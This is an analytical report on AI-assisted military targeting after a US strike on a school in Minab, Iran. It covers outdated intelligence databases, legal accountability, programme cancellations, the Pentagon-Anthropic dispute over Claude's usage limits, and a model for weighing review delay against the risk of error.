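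The stricter refresh is the most valuable of these if it requires a recent image every time, because it then works even when nobody suspects a problem. A flag for inconsistent records appears only when two sources disagree, as they did at Minab, where the school had a website and the database listed a base. It may miss a clinic that opened last month, or families who have moved into an empty barracks. An enemy could also list an ammunition depot as a school on a public map, so analysts still have to examine each flagged case and cannot simply cancel the strike.

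Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's official intelligence databases. If the new software flags a building and an analyst confirms that it is a school, somebody still has to change the entry in the official database. Until then, staff who retrieve the target from the database through another system will get the old description. Something similar went wrong in 2019, when an analyst had the right answer but it did not reach the database. A lasting fix would need a working replacement for MIDB and a requirement to resolve every analyst's objection, whichever tool the analyst used to raise it.

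Commanders can also ignore a flag, as they reportedly ignored the warnings before the war. The Yeshiva World mentions no rule that puts a flagged target on hold until staff have resolved the conflict. Without one, a headquarters in a hurry could again treat flags as advice, particularly if there are many and most turn out to be harmless.

It is also unclear how much the people making these changes knew about the causes. After a notable strike, the DIA almost always carries out a detailed third stage of damage assessment, using all available images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had not ordered this stage by early July, and that only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went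 back years. But American forces were still attacking Iran at the time, and lessons from the interviews could have helped commanders avoid a similar mistake.

Central Command could test the new version of Maven on old target lists. The software ought to flag the school in Minab, but that result alone would prove little, because the engineers had this case in mind when they changed it. A better test would mix a few hundred buildings known to have changed use with several thousand that have not, from several countries, and count both the missed changes and the false flags. The test should also record what reviewers do with each flag, because they might approve a strike despite a correct warning.

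## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A state is responsible under international law when its forces unlawfully attack civilians, even if no individual committed a crime. Punishing a person is much harder, because a prosecutor usually has to prove that someone meant to attack civilians or neglected a specific duty. Either is difficult to prove when many people and a computer program passed along the same wrong record.

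| Who | What someone has to show | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke the law of war | Compensation, apology, reform |
| A commander | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to act, or neglected a duty | Prosecution, loss of command |
| An operator or reviewer | Intent to attack civilians, or neglect of a known duty | Prosecution, reprimand |
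| Staff who keep the data | Neglect of a known duty to keep records correct | Court-martial for service members, dismissal for civilians |
| The supplier | A breach of contract, or a defect that a court agrees to examine | Loss of the contract, rarely damages |

### Precautions and doubt

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* points out that the Pentagon's legal manual has called feasible precautions "a legal requirement" since 2023. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's officer with 83 seconds before a missile arrives can check very little, but a planner who intends to bomb a building next month can order a new photograph.

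Shoker and Dorsey argue that when a tool makes an extra precaution feasible, the law may expect a force to take it. Comparing old and recent images of the first-day targets in Iran would have taken ten analysts about two days, so the Pentagon would find it hard to argue that this check was infeasible for targets that were buildings.

The Protocol's presumption of civilian status in case of doubt also covers places such as schools and houses. The Pentagon's 2023 manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text gives a percentage, so the law does not settle whether a label that is right 90% of the time leaves too much doubt.

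The presumption protects people only if the person deciding knows there is doubt. If software turns a score of 62 out of 100 into the word "barracks", a lawyer who sees only the word has no reason to hesitate. The display should therefore show the score and the age of the record behind it.

### Why honest mistakes rarely lead to punishment

In his legal analysis of the Minab strike, Orenstein separates the question of whether the attack broke the law from whether anyone committed a crime. He concludes that failing to verify a fixed site violates the duty to take precautions, even if staff sincerely believed it was a naval base. American doctrine excuses good-faith mistakes only if the belief was reasonable. Human Rights Watch (2026) also rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" and urged the Pentagon to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

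A war crime requires more than a violation of the laws of war. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack a civilian object intentionally, and Orenstein thinks even gross negligence would not meet that standard. An officer who believed that the school was a barracks did not intend to hit a school. The United States is not a party to the treaty, and its own war crimes law exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks.

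Just Security's article on the investigation goes further than Orenstein and counts a reckless failure to take precautions as a war crime. That view has some support in case law, since the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, so the reported warnings about old target data could matter a great deal. But those warnings concerned the target list in general, and a prosecutor would still have to show that a commander understood the danger to civilians.

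Orenstein thinks a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the American military's criminal code. A prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused intended to hit a school. But the code covers uniformed service members, so it generally does not apply to a civilian intelligence analyst or software engineer.

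Earlier cases suggest that penalties for bad data are usually mild. In 1999 American aircraft killed three people when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. In August 2021 an American missile killed ten members of one family in Kabul, including seven children. According to ProPublica, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin apologised, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

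Analysts who expect a court-martial for every misread image will hide their mistakes, and reviewers will reject valid targets to protect themselves. But if nobody is ever punished for a wrongful strike, a commander in a hurry has little personal reason to spend two days on checks. A military can address both problems by treating an analyst who misreads an image more leniently than an officer who ignores a warning or skips a required check.

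### Shared blame and the nearest human

Many people handled the school's outdated record, including the Defense Intelligence Agency staff who supplied it, the officers at Central Command who turned it into coordinates, and whoever approved the strike. Orenstein adds that a military lawyer who relied on the same data would not have found the error. If they all followed procedure, a prosecutor would struggle to prove dereliction against any of them.

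Software makes responsibility even harder to assign, because an officer can say that it was reasonable to trust an approved tool. That defence should depend on how the force tested the tool. If silent running, in which the tool's output isn't used for decisions, showed that it mislabels one building in 1,000, the officer had some grounds for trust. If nobody measured the error rate, the commander who put the tool into use bears more responsibility than the officer who was told to use it.

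The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of a different outcome, in which one person takes the blame for a whole system. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that people tend to blame the operator closest to an accident, even when that operator had little control over an automated system, and that this protects the system's reputation. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame, although a control-panel light had led them to think that an open valve was closed. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target could end up in the same position, because the reviewer's name is on the approval and the people who set the pace may appear nowhere in the file.

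The usual reply is that command responsibility already covers such cases. The commander chose to use the tool and set the tempo, and answers for what the unit does, so the operator need not take all the blame. This describes military discipline well. A navy can relieve a captain of command if the ship ran aground while the captain was asleep.

Criminal law covers much less. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of a violation. Orenstein writes that the commander must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the Statute's test for civilian superiors. Commanders are also liable only for crimes that their subordinates committed. If an analyst made an honest mistake, there may be no crime, so accountability depends on superiors willing to use their disciplinary powers.

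In the wartime cases above, individuals more often escaped punishment than were punished too harshly. The Pentagon also cleared the captain and crew of the *Vincennes*. Elish's argument fits the official explanations better than the penalties. Even when a finding of "human error" is accurate, the deadline, the display and the database may remain unchanged.

### Claims against states and suppliers

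Families can rarely enforce a state's responsibility in court. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, passengers' relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims against both in 1992 because they arose from combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The payment followed a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, so it depended on a government taking up the families' claims.

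Suppliers therefore have more to fear from losing a contract than from a lawsuit. The Pentagon has also moved towards making more of the decisions about how AI is used. In 2026 it ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A company with no say over how a force uses its model can fairly argue that it should not answer for a badly chosen target.

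The company still knows things that the force does not, such as the conditions in which its model fails. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove that their use of these tools complies with the law, and companies to give states the information they need to do so. A contract could require a supplier to report known faults and announce every update. If the supplier then hid a fault, the government could pursue it for a clear breach of contract.

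### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support tools because of how it defines an autonomous weapon. The original 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Software that recommends a building to an officer as a target does not fit this definition, however strongly it influences the officer's choice. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

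The gap also matters for individuals. A charge of dereliction requires proof of a duty, which is much easier to establish when a written rule says that someone must test a tool or refresh a record.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, last revised in January 2023, and ordered a review every year after that (CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which could bring decision-support tools under the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. The update could also loosen the rules, and Democrats in Congress told NOTUS they fear it will weaken safety protocols and human input.

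Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for international rules. Governments could include decision-support tools in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, open separate talks, or rely on existing law alone. They do not choose among these options because they think the answer depends on political will. They recommend that governments consider whether separate talks are needed, apply lessons about human oversight from the weapons talks, and fund research on the remaining questions.

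The existing talks have experienced negotiators, but they centre on whether a user can foresee and control what a weapon does after activation. With decision-support tools, the main legal worry is that people rely on the software for judgements the law expects them to make themselves. A treaty clause requiring a human decision would not address this, since a person already makes the decision.

Shoker and Dorsey propose requiring proof before deployment that a tool, together with its users and their pace of work, can operate within the law. They also want independent auditors to examine both the software and the people using it. A single government could adopt both measures without waiting for a treaty, and staged deployment would produce much of the proof. The difficulty is finding auditors who have the necessary clearances and do not report to the commander who wants the tool.

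### What followed the Minab strike

No disciplinary action over Minab had become public by late November 2026. The command investigation is an administrative process whose results can support discipline, according to Reuters (2026). It is not a criminal inquiry, but its head must refer any sign of a crime to military criminal investigators. Hegseth fired Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, in August 2025, before the strike, so the dismissal was not a penalty for it.

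Political leaders have shown little interest in assigning responsibility. When reporters asked President Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty" (Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*). In June he also said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had carried out the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

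Congress has pressed for the inquiry's unpublished report without much success. Lawmakers said Central Command had held on to it since April (KEYT). A letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the full, unredacted investigation and a version fit for publication by 20 July. The Senate's draft defence bill would block three-quarters of Hegseth's office travel money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026), until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm (AP (2026)). Secrecy may justify withholding parts of the report from the public, but Congress's defence committees routinely handle classified material.

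The Pentagon was faster after its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people.

It is not publicly known whether the families in Minab have received any money. Pentagon policy allows apologies, condolence payments and medical care. Just Security advises the Pentagon to check with victims that publicity would not endanger them before announcing such plans, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that nobody has paid.

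Before the war began, the Pentagon cut the staff who specialised in preventing and investigating civilian harm. It had adopted a plan in 2022 to place such specialists in targeting teams, after the Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation of other air strikes. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the programme had shrunk by about 90% by the time of the Minab strike. Its main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, went from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey cite. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general called civilian protection efforts largely "inactive".

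The staff who spoke to ProPublica said nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. A specialist who routinely looked for schools near targets would have had a good chance of noticing the one at Minab, but only if they had opened the file. The loss of staff has a clearer effect on accountability. A study of more than 200 American investigations of civilian harm, cited by Just Security, found that the military relied mainly on its own records and rarely interviewed witnesses or visited the site. At Minab those records were the source of the error, and the Pentagon had lost many of the people who knew how to check them against other sources.

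### Records that investigators need

An investigator can assign responsibility only if the headquarters recorded what each person knew at the time. A useful log for each target would contain the following:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The screen as the reviewer saw it, including scores and the age of the data | Did the tool show any doubt? |
| The version of the model and database, and the threshold in use | Did an update or a changed setting cause the error? |
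| The time spent on each review, and the images the reviewer opened | Did anyone check the evidence? |
| The number of targets per reviewer, and who set the deadline | Did the reviewer have a fair chance of finding the error? |
| The reasons for accepting or overriding the tool's output | Was the decision reasonable at the time? |
| Each warning or objection, its recipient and the reply | Who knew about the risk? |
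| What the force learned after the strike | Was the target what the file claimed? |

At Minab, the record of warnings and replies would probably matter most, because it could show whether the 2019 note reached anyone able to change the database and which officers read the later messages about old data. In his letter, Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for staff to review it afterwards.

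At 10 megabytes per target, logs for all 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Written reasons are a greater burden, since a one-minute note on each of 1,000 targets takes about 17 working hours. It is better to require a short note whether the reviewer agrees with the tool or overrides it, or to ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals. Asking for reasons only on overrides would save time, but agreeing would then be less work than disagreeing, and tired reviewers would agree more often.

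Logs can also mislead. A file can be open for 20 minutes without anyone reading it, and officers may learn to paste in the same safe phrase each time. A log that records only the reviewer's time would make Elish's problem worse, because it would show that a captain spent 20 seconds on a target but not that a general had asked for 1,000 targets by morning.

The command under investigation should not hold the only copy of the logs. Investigators also need a legal right to open them without the commander's permission, because defence leaders could still block access to a copy held elsewhere. The inspector general reported that defence leaders had "withheld access" to the tools that track the civilian protection programme.

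## When does a scandal end a programme?

Scandals have closed military data programmes that collected information about a country's own citizens. The deaths at the Minab school did not close the Maven Smart System, which has grown since the strike.

One argument for introducing a tool slowly is that a single public failure may end a useful programme, so extra testing protects years of later use. Suppose a tool would be used for ten years, testing would delay it by six months, and a scandal would typically close the programme halfway through. Closure would then lose five years of use and the delay would lose half a year, so the delay increases expected use if it lowers the chance of closure by more than ten percentage points. If that chance was only 5% to begin with, testing cannot lower it that far, and the delay would have to be justified by the other reasons for testing.

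### Programmes that watched citizens

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a programme to search public and private records for signs of terrorist plots. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts its 2003 budget at $10 million for a prototype and $137.5 million for the research that might feed into it. Critics objected that the programme would search the records of millions of innocent Americans. Early in 2003 Congress demanded a detailed report by 20 May as a condition of further funding. The Pentagon renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer the press learned that the DARPA office running the programme also planned a market for bets on events such as terrorist attacks. The office's head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, resigned.

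In September Congress cut off all the programme's money and ordered the office closed immediately, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003). But the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows that the ban did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, as described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence gathered wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

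Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices, and that Congress had left alone a similar $64 million programme that used some of the same researchers. According to *TIA Lives On*, the prototype that tied the other tools together was among the parts that moved to a research unit at National Security Agency headquarters. The prototype had included privacy technology, which the new owners may have dropped or scaled back. If they did, the scandal led to weaker privacy protection without ending work on the tool.

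A slower rollout would probably not have saved the programme. It was still mostly research when Congress closed it, and its critics objected to its purpose more than to its error rate.

The Dutch army set up its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to analyse information about the pandemic and its effects on society. In November the newspaper NRC reported that the centre had been gathering data on Dutch citizens and protest groups, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted the work within weeks. An independent inquiry later concluded that the centre had no legal basis for handling personal data in this way. A lawyer's review before the centre collected any data might have prevented this problem, but more accurate software would not have.

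### Suppliers that withdrew

The 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven changed who did the work but did not end the programme. Thousands of employees signed a letter against helping to analyse drone video, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew its contract when it ran out the following year. Its departure looked at the time like a serious threat to Maven, but the Pentagon found other companies and expanded the project to more sites. The protest also changed what Google would sell for some years, but in February 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

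In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, reviewed the claims and found evidence for parts of them. In September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used, but continued its other business with the Israeli military.

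The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the scandal caused the unit some disruption but probably did not end the surveillance programme. Storage is easier to replace than software that staff have spent years adapting to their work, so other tools might be harder to move.

### Maven after Minab

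The Minab strike is a hard test for the argument that failures end programmes, because many of the dead were children and officials linked Maven to the target. Harper reports that in March 2026, within weeks of the strike, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven an established acquisition programme by the end of September. The number of users roughly doubled between January and September. James Mazol, the Pentagon research official, said the department was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau, and that "everybody wants this" after seeing what it can do.

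Much of this growth had begun before the strike. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of the Maven contract to more than $1 billion in 2025, so keeping the programme was partly a decision to stay on course. The scandal led to changes in the software and the rules for refreshing targets, and Maven might have grown even faster without it. But nothing suggests that the Pentagon seriously considered shutting Maven down.

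Maven has also become harder to close because it has replaced several older systems, as Croxton reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). If a headquarters has retired its old systems, suspending the new one takes away its map, its record of supplies and its target lists at once. A force that wants to be able to suspend a tool should therefore keep a way of working without it, even though this means paying for two systems and practising with both.

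In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Its paper, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, said states should lift the moratorium only once their systems were predictable, explainable and traceable, and did not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. People would also have to keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale the human mind can handle.

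The phrase "as the basis for" is somewhat open to interpretation. A tool that warns that a building may be a school would probably remain legal, while one that nominates the building as a target would not. The United States has not adopted the moratorium and was still adding Maven users three months after the call.

Human Rights Watch also argues that withdrawing a system that a force fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard, because the attacks have already happened and closing the programme does not help their victims. This weakens the argument from survival.

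Congress has not passed a law to suspend Maven either. The clause in the Senate's draft defence bill that would withhold Hegseth's travel money is meant to obtain investigations of civilian harm, not to restrict the software. Lawmakers have gone further on nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have banned spending on any system that lets AI launch them without meaningful human control. It never became law, but the defence act for 2025 included a weaker statement of policy in favour of keeping people in launch decisions.

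### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A force can also lose a working tool because it cannot agree on terms with the supplier. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this happened with Claude, the language model built into Maven. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave its maker, Anthropic, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because the company could not see how the military used the model or enforce the terms by technical means.

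In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

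Hegseth argued that the military must be free to use a model for every lawful purpose, and that a company which forbids some lawful uses is seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, added that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour. He also objected that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use.

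On its face, neither restriction barred the way American forces used Maven in Iran, where people formally approved the targets. The dispute was about who decides on future uses, and no publicly reported error by Claude led to it.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept his terms, and it refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. American forces still had Anthropic's model when the war with Iran began the next day.

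Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She also noted that on 4 March, after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here".

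The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the person's motives do not matter. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that the next supplier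 would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being given the label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's decision blocks the wider bans on its use by other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again, because Lin recognised that it is free to choose its own supplier.

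In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The court treated wartime need as a reason to let the Pentagon choose its suppliers, even if that meant removing a model its forces were using.

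Careful testing could not have prevented this loss, but a force can prepare for one like it. It can settle which uses the contract allows before staff depend on the tool, and run a second supplier's model silently beside the first. A force with no tested alternative when a deadline arrives has to choose between a gap in service and a model whose error rate it does not know.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

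The broadest evidence on why governments abandon such tools comes from civilian services. In the Data Justice Lab study *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 systems, more than half of them in policing and justice, and studied 12 in detail, conducting 23 interviews.

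They then recorded every factor that had contributed to each decision. Most systems had more than one, so the figures add up to 147.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
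| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked, and staged deployment can help most with this problem. Nine systems ended after a pilot or test. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside researchers to evaluate burglary-prediction software, and their review informed its decision not to adopt it. Testing succeeded in such cases because the government learned that the tool was not worth keeping before it depended on it.

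Another 31 systems were already in use when governments stopped them. Media criticism played a part in 17 of these cases, and official reviews or legal challenges in 18. Publicity often worked slowly. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly pursued thousands of people and ran for almost four years despite press coverage and official reviews. Even for domestic programmes, a scandal may need support from a court or an auditor before a government ends the programme.

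The study has limits that matter here. The 18 entries that were not pilots, systems in early development or systems in use are bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition, that governments appear to have imposed before using the technology. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not be exhaustive. They relied on public information, so they were more likely to find cancellations that made news. They also did not count the systems that survived, so the 61 could be about 10% of 600 systems or about 1% of 6,000. An air force abroad also faces lawsuits from the people it harms less often than a welfare office does.

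### Comparing the cases

The table sets the military cases side by side. The entries on wartime need and other suppliers are judgements.

| Case | Legal basis | Citizens at home affected? | Other supplier or agency? | Wartime need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Lawful research, until Congress cut it off | Yes | Yes, intelligence agencies | High | Closed, parts continued |
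| Dutch army centre, 2020 | Missing | Yes | Not for the same work | None | Halted |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | A valid contract | No | Yes | Moderate | Programme grew |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Breach of the supplier's terms | No, mainly Palestinians under occupation | Probably | High | Some services lost |
| Maven after Minab, 2026 | Lawfulness of the strike in dispute | No | Not quickly | High | Programme grew |
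| Anthropic and Claude, 2026 | Contract terms and two supply chain laws | Only as a possible future use | Yes | High | Model excluded |

Governments closed the two programmes that handled the personal data of people who could vote against the ministers or lawmakers responsible. The people killed in Minab could not vote in the United States, and their families have little chance of bringing a case there. Microsoft did act on behalf of foreigners, but it answered to its employees, customers and investors, and it could withdraw a service without ending the unit's work.

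The availability of a substitute seems to affect whether work continues after a closure. Where another company or agency could take over, the work mostly went on under a different name or contract. This is good news for a commander who fears losing a capability, but a closure may therefore protect civilians less than it appears to.

Wartime need protects a programme less reliably. Congress closed Total Information Awareness two years after the September 2001 attacks, while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. But it kept the tools for use against foreigners, which fits the pattern that the location of the people affected matters more than the urgency of the threat.

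The survival argument has some force for a tool that searches citizens' records, though a legal basis and limits on the data protect the programme more than a low error rate does. These cases give a commander little reason to expect that a terrible mistake will end a programme that uses a tool to propose targets abroad. The case for testing such a tool has to rest mainly on the deaths that testing can prevent and on whether the tool works.

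Fear of closure can also encourage secrecy. A headquarters can lower the risk of a scandal by making fewer mistakes or by letting fewer people find out about them, and the second is often easier. Parts of Total Information Awareness survived in a classified annex, and Hegseth's advisers reportedly held back the Minab inquiry until after an election. An officer who defends slow deployment because it protects the programme should therefore also want errors reported to someone outside it.

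These six cases do not establish how likely a scandal is to end a programme. Even if they were a random sample, two closures out of six would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. The sample is not random because it includes only famous cases, leaving out secret programmes that ended quietly or survived an error nobody reported. The cases also differ in several ways at once. Both closed programmes affected citizens at home, but they were also new and had few users who would have fought to keep them, whereas Maven had tens of thousands of users. Estimating the probability would require a list of every comparable programme that governments started, including its failures and what happened afterwards, and armed forces do not publish one.

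## How can delay be weighed against error?

A further review of a target is worth the delay if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the value of the opportunities lost while waiting. Written as a rule, this means reviewing further when

*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V* × (1 − *s*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the proposal is wrong |
| *e* | Share of mistakes that the review catches |
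| *H* | Harm done by acting on a wrong proposal |
| *V* | Value of acting on a correct proposal |
| *s* | Chance that the opportunity remains after the delay |

Weighing delay against error means comparing the harm that review prevents with the loss that delay causes. Review prevents harm only if the tool's proposal is wrong and the reviewer notices. The loss from delay arises only if the proposal is right and the target has gone by the time the review ends.

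### A building, a truck and a missile

The numbers below are invented. An ordinary correct strike has a value of 1, and a strike on the wrong building or truck has a value of −10.

| Case | *p* | *e* | *H* | *V* | *s* | Gain from review | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed building | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Moving truck | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
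| Incoming missile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 76 |

The building and the truck differ only in *s*. Of 1,000 proposals of either kind, 50 are wrong, and the review catches 30 of those. With buildings, the delay loses about one of the 950 real targets, so the review is clearly worthwhile. With trucks, it loses 475, or about 16 for each mistake prevented, and a commander who accepts these numbers should strike without the extra review.

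For the missile, *H* and *V* are both 100 because losing a ship or destroying an airliner could kill hundreds of people. A check of a few seconds catches few mistakes, and four times out of five the crew loses its chance to intercept, so waiting causes far more deaths than it prevents.

The rule compares acting now with acting after a review, but a crew can also choose not to act. Near an airfield with civilian traffic, like the one close to the *Vincennes*, *p* may be far above 5%. If *p* is above 50%, firing does more harm than good on average, because *H* and *V* are equal in this example. Better evidence would then help the crew more than a few extra seconds.

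The calculation leaves out two possibilities, neither of which changes the answers. Reviewers sometimes reject real targets, and if they reject 10% of them, the loss rises to about 0.10 for the building and 0.52 for the truck. A wrongly marked truck may also drive off before anyone attacks it, which raises the gain for trucks from 0.30 to 0.40.

The length of the review matters more. Suppose trucks leave at a steady rate, with half gone after ten minutes, and reviewers catch the most obvious mistakes first.

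| Length of review | *e* | *s* | Gain | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.18 |

A two-minute check is worth making even though the ten-minute one is not. If headquarters staff only ask whether there is time for the full procedure, they will skip some short checks they should have made.

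### How much harm a mistake does

For the truck, the ten-minute review becomes worthwhile when *H* exceeds about 16. On an empty road, *H* might be 2, and the commander should not wait. In a crowded market, *H* might be 50, and even the review is not enough. Reviewers would still miss 20 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, and those mistakes would do as much harm as 1,000 correct strikes do good. The list contains only 950 real targets, so the harm would outweigh the good. The force should not strike until it has better evidence or the truck has left the market.

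For the building, the review is worth the delay even if *H* is as low as 0.03, so nobody needs a precise estimate of the harm.

*H* also includes harm to the military campaign, which depends on the kind of war. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) argues that civilian deaths do little to stop an army from winning a war between states. In a counterinsurgency, however, an army depends on local people for information and support. War on the Rocks describes an Afghan elder who had strongly supported the American presence in his district. After a personal rival gave American forces false information about him, they hunted him, and he began a deadly insurrection. The harm from a mistake like that can outweigh the gains from many correct strikes.

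The military part of *H* may therefore be smaller in a war like the one with Iran. The harm to the people killed is the same in both kinds of war, and a commander who counts only the military part will review too little.

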